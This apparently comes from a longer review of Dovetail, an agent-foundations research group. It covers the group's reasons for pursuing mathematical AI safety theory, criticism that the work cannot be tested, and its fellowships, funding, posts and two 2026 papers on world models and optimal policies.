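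The flips don't determine the coin's exact bias, since coins with slightly different biases could produce the same flips. The open problem is whether, whenever a noisy summary of this kind roughly meets both conditions, there is also one that does about as well and that the data almost completely determine. *Natural Latents* doesn't settle this, and Dovetail has no confirmed solution. In a post that Dovetail lists among its writings, one writer also disputes the related idea that the world itself pushes different minds towards the same concepts, and thinks any agreement comes almost entirely from similarities between the minds.

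### Dovetail's case for the work

Dovetail believes powerful AI poses an urgent existential risk, but it admits that everyone who believes this relies on conceptual arguments, which many machine learning engineers don't accept. The arguments also give little guidance on how to proceed safely, other than not to proceed. The group thinks many parts of these arguments could become theorems, which would let a sceptic identify exactly which assumption to reject. Theorems can't show that the assumptions hold for a real AI system, though, so some of the dispute would remain.

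The group also wants to clarify confused concepts. The Good Regulator Theorem is an example of why this is useful. More than 1,700 works cite Conant and Ashby's paper, but its proof doesn't establish the claim about models in its title. A careful restatement corrects the mismatch without new mathematics.

In its larger plan, Dovetail is betting that an AI system's safety depends largely on general properties, such as how strongly it optimizes and whether it does so only in a limited domain. It is also betting that mathematics is an efficient way to understand those properties and that developers will be able to apply the results. The theorems so far establish something about the information in a policy but little about architecture, and no developer is known to have used Dovetail's results to make a system safer. Altair once wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that an additional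 person would do more good by slowing AI down than by joining the field, but he made an exception for himself because he thought he was better suited to theory.

### The objection that nobody can check the theory

In *Agent foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Altair (2025) described his work as neither quite science nor mathematics. He is trying to understand something real, but by proving theorems, and he wrote that it was "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant". He argued that powerful agents don't exist yet and that creating them to study them would be too dangerous. He compared his field to the theory of computation, much of which was developed before electronic computers.

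An anonymous commenter on the post argued that most elegant mathematics is never applied to anything, and that people remember the exceptions because they are exceptional. Without experiments, the commenter said, researchers have no way to discover that they chose the wrong definitions. The commenter added that humans and current AI models are at least partly agents, so a theory of agents should make predictions about them, and doubted that agency would be as easy to formalize as computation. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which he thinks similarly avoids tests.

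Altair replied that by "experiments" he didn't mean all contact with reality. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he would look for concrete applications once he had a theory that made strong claims. But he wrote, "I don't even have one yet, so there's not really anything to check." He told Showell that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. A commenter called aysja defended the general approach, pointing out that relativity and information theory also began with abstract reasoning. The anonymous commenter answered that such ideas succeeded only after scientists had tested and corrected them.

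The objection is strongest against Altair's claim that experiments on existing models would be useless to him. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem in his area and then tested it on small trained agents. They found that the method still works when its main assumption fails, which the proof could not establish. Dovetail could test Cifuentes's simpler goals in the same way.

The two 2026 papers contain complete proofs, so the complaint that the field has no finished mathematics is weaker than it was in August 2025. But their theorems are about small, idealized environments and are not the general theory of agency that Altair wants. He had been working on that theory for more than three years when he wrote his reply, and said he would not be surprised if it took a few more.

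## Who were the fellows, and what did they produce?

Dovetail has advertised three rounds of fellowships, one in 2024 with LTFF money and one each in 2025 and 2026 with ARIA money. The first group wrote eight blog posts and no papers. Two papers with complete proofs followed in February 2026, one by a new fellow and one by Harwood, Altair and another member of the first group.

### The first fellowship

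Altair received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow, almost certainly Harwood, carried on from Altair's AI Safety Camp project and didn't have to compete for a place. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair recalls two clear types of applicant: people who already belonged to the community around LessWrong and agent foundations, and people who seemed to be applying for anything related to AI. He turned some down because they weren't interested in the field or didn't know enough mathematics, and others because they were too advanced for him to help.

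Harwood was the only one of the four with a doctorate. According to Dovetail, José Pedro Faustino was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo, Dalcy Ku was an undergraduate at Harvard, and Daniel C was taking a master's degree in applied mathematics at Imperial College London.

Altair paid the fellows $25 an hour. By mid-February 2025 he had paid them about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. If they shared the hours equally, each worked about half-time for three months. That was less than he had planned for, which left more money for the extension. He also spent $2,600 on the website, $800 on graphic design, $240 on copy-editing and $200 on running and editing a set of talks. About $32,000 of the $60,000 grant remained, and he expected to spend nearly all of it on the extension.

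Altair let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, so all four worked on different problems. He came to think this was partly a mistake. The fellows collaborated less than they could have, he couldn't keep up with the technical details of four projects, and some fellows would probably have been just as happy sharing one. The whole group met weekly, but mostly for brief updates. He wished he had asked everyone to present their work to the others after a few weeks. The reading sessions the fellows organized themselves went better.

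### The eight posts

| Author | Explainers | New results | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harwood | The Good Regulator Theorem | A more general Good Regulator Theorem; the size of lookup tables | Against the idea that the world pushes minds towards the same concepts |
| Ku | Two posts on causal world models | None | None |
| Faustino | The Internal Model Principle | None | None |
| Daniel C | None | None | A dialogue on ontology identification |

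Ontology identification means finding which parts of an AI system's internal model correspond to the things people care about. According to the schedule in *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion*, Daniel C also spoke about it at an online event for the group, where Ku discussed selection theorems about structure and Altair spoke on "What is a world model?"

Altair encouraged the explainers because he thinks most research is badly explained, and because writing one shows the writer what they don't yet understand. In *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, Harwood says the best guide to the theorem he could find was 44 pages long and spent the first 15 on basics such as conditional probability. Ku's posts cover a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which says roughly that an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes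 must have learned which things in that environment cause which others. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* introduces the idea, and *Proof Explained for "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* goes through the proof in detail.

The more substantial of the two new results is *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Harwood's regulator receives only some evidence about the system's state, such as a weather forecast, and chance can also affect the outcome. Wentworth had proved a version for regulators that maximize utility, but he wasn't sure whether it also held for regulators that minimize entropy.

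Entropy is harder to minimize because you can't choose the regulator's response to each forecast separately. Suppose the regulator keeps a room at exactly 18°C when rain is forecast and exactly 22°C when sun is forecast. The temperature is perfectly predictable once you know the forecast. But if the two forecasts are equally common, the overall temperature has one bit of entropy, and keeping the room at the same temperature for both would reduce that to zero.

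Harwood found that this doesn't prevent a proof. Suppose that after one particular forecast the regulator sometimes turns on the heating and sometimes does nothing. The overall distribution of temperatures is then a mixture of two distributions, one from always heating after that forecast and one from never heating after it. If the two differ, the mixture has more entropy than at least one of them, so the regulator would do better to stop randomizing. If they are the same, randomizing gains nothing, and the theorem's simplicity condition rules out randomizing.

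A similar argument shows that a good regulator responds in the same way to different forecasts that imply the same probabilities of cold, mild and hot weather. It therefore acts as if it had worked out the probabilities from the forecast and then thrown the forecast away. This is closer to having a model than anything in the original theorem, but only in terms of behaviour. Harwood points out that the result does not show what is inside the regulator.

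A commenter objected that a real thermostat controls temperature without modelling anything, and asked for one practical system to which the theorem applies. Harwood answered that it was a toy model and that he didn't think he could find an example that would meet all the objections. He said he was interested in the theory of optimization, not in building thermostats, and had wanted to resolve the question Wentworth left open. The result's value is in settling a small theoretical question that few people outside the field had asked.

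The other result, in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, is smaller still. Harwood argues that even a table compressed as efficiently as possible grows as it gains entries, so with enough entries it must be longer than a program that computes the answers. He calls this "not particularly surprising or complex" and says he just wanted it written up somewhere.

### Why there were no papers

Altair's main explanation was that the group had no results worth publishing yet. He thought someone more skilled at writing papers could have produced some from the same material, but that those papers would mostly have wasted readers' time. He also thought the AI safety community on LessWrong was mostly wrong to avoid academic publication, and he was open to the idea that aiming for papers would lead to more results.

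Altair also believed that work in agent foundations usually takes more than three months, and his fellows had spent most of that time learning the background. Participants in similar programmes often finish a paper in three months, usually because they can train a small model, run an experiment and report whatever happens. Others work under a professor who already has a laboratory and small projects to hand out.

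But he accepted part of the blame. He knew of people who had, in three months, produced the kind of results he wanted, and he suspected that the explainers had taken time from research. He was also unsure of his own ability, and wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." People kept funding him, joining his groups and inviting him to workshops, but he had seen others get all of that without, in his opinion, making good use of it.

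Altair also tried to get more rigorous results by hiring contractors to write proofs of the Internal Model Principle and the Good Regulator Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Many people were interested, but the attempt failed because he soon decided the work would cost far more than it was worth. AI systems have since become much better at writing Lean proofs, so the same work would probably cost far less now.

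### The ARIA-funded fellowships

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | LTFF | ARIA | ARIA |
| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year full-time (about £17 an hour) | £62,400 a year full-time (£30 an hour) |
| First term | 3 months | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Extension | 4 months | Up to 1 year for some | If funding allowed |

Full-time pay for the ten weeks rose from about £6,900 in 2025 to £12,000 in 2026. The selection process was more demanding than that of most short fellowships. In 2025, Dovetail asked applicants to do three interviews and write a research proposal, for which it paid them £200. By its next advertisement, Dovetail had dropped the interview about the proposal but still asked for the proposal and paid £200 for it. Funding conditions required the 2026 fellows to start by 1 June and finish by mid-August.

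Dovetail estimated in both advertisements that a new fellow needs about six weeks to learn the background, which leaves only four of the ten weeks for research. The group said in 2025 that research on its questions usually takes longer than ten weeks to produce results, but it still required every fellow to write something up.

At least seven people took part in the winter 2025–26 fellowship. The talk dates below come from the schedule in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*.

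| Fellow | Project | Scheduled talk (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago Cifuentes | Which agents must contain world models | 31 January |
| Léo Cymbalista | An introduction to computational mechanics, which studies the smallest models that can predict a process | 31 January |
| Winter Cross | Whether robust finite policies must have structure | 7 February |
| Margot Stakenborg | What "world model" means in machine learning, and what physics can add | 12 February |
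| Guillermo Martin | When a reward function can represent an agent's preferences | 17 February |
| Robert Adragna | Whether language models learn natural abstractions | None confirmed |
| Vardhan | Which agents a finite-state machine can describe | None confirmed |

Several of these projects aimed to clarify a concept or survey a literature. Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate, was finishing an explainer and hoped to use it to specify when one random process is modelling another. Vardhan had written a short report with definitions, toy examples and some minor lemmas. Martin wanted to formalize some of the main results about rewards in Lean, the kind of work Altair had found too expensive a year earlier.

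Adragna raised a problem for the theory of natural latents. The information shared by a collection of dogs might be a natural latent, which would help explain why different minds have the concept "dog". But any smaller group of those dogs also shares information, and ten dogs can form more than 1,000 groups. If each group has its own natural latent, the theory must also explain why people learn "dog" and not a concept for one of the other groups.

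Cross's title, "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", is the closest to Dovetail's central question because it makes a claim about structure, not only about the information in an agent's behaviour. A published proof of that claim would matter more to the group's agenda than another theorem about behaviour, but none has been confirmed.

### The two papers

Cifuentes became a fellow in November 2025, and his paper is dated 4 February 2026. It extends Richens and colleagues' world-model theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. Randomness makes an agent's choices less informative. In the example of the lever and the hatch, 100 pulls guarantee an error of at most about 0.048 if the agent never randomizes, and at most about 0.074 if it does. Cifuentes's proof covers only agents allowed to fall less than 50% short of the best possible success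 rate, because an agent allowed to fall 50% short could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and reveal nothing.

This is a real improvement on the theorem, though a fairly natural one. Cifuentes says his proof for random agents uses the same strategy as the original. Other people were also working on the problem, and Harwood and colleagues credit both his paper and a March 2026 paper by Aran Nayebi, *What capable agents must know*, for extensions of this kind. Some of these results would therefore probably have appeared soon without Dovetail, but Cifuentes's simpler goals are a more distinctive contribution.

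In the second paper, Harwood, Faustino and Altair calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. The answer is n log₂ m bits for n states and m actions. This is exactly the number of bits needed to write the policy down, since choosing one of m actions takes log₂ m bits and the policy does this once for each of the n states. The difficult part is proving that almost every environment has exactly one best policy. It is simpler to prove that no policy is favoured over the others, because swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is. This argument also works if some environments are more likely than others, provided that the labels on the actions don't affect how likely an environment is.

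Altair can therefore no longer say he has no result, although the paper lists Harwood and Faustino, both from the first fellowship, as its equal main contributors. The $24,000 in wages that LTFF's grant had paid by February 2025 now looks like a better investment, because it helped train two people who later proved a theorem, and one of them now leads the group with Altair. But they might have done similar work elsewhere, and ARIA paid for the paper itself.

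Cifuentes's speed also weakens the claim that publishable work in the field takes more than three months. He had the advantage of a precise theorem to improve, which most of the first fellows lacked. Dovetail had suggested adapting that theorem in its 2025 advertisement. By 2026 it was giving applicants one-page descriptions of problems with a clear mathematical form, which seems a sensible response to what had worked. The risk is that fellows will choose problems because they are easy to state, and give less attention to the harder question of how behaviour relates to structure.

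### Later posts

Most of the group's other confirmed writing since then is by Harwood. He published an informal version of the paper on optimal policies and two posts on Touchette and Lloyd's theorem about control and information. The second post goes through the proof with worked examples. He also wrote an explainer of "condensation", a theory by Sam Eisenstat, whose research programme SFF also supports. Harwood thought Eisenstat's paper was very good but hard to read.

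In another project, Harwood and Jeremy Gillen planned to try for a bounty that Wentworth and Lorell had offered for a proof about natural latents. Just before they started, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their own and closed the bounty. Harwood and Gillen went ahead anyway, since they had wanted practice with the proofs.

No paper by the fellows recruited for summer 2026 is confirmed.
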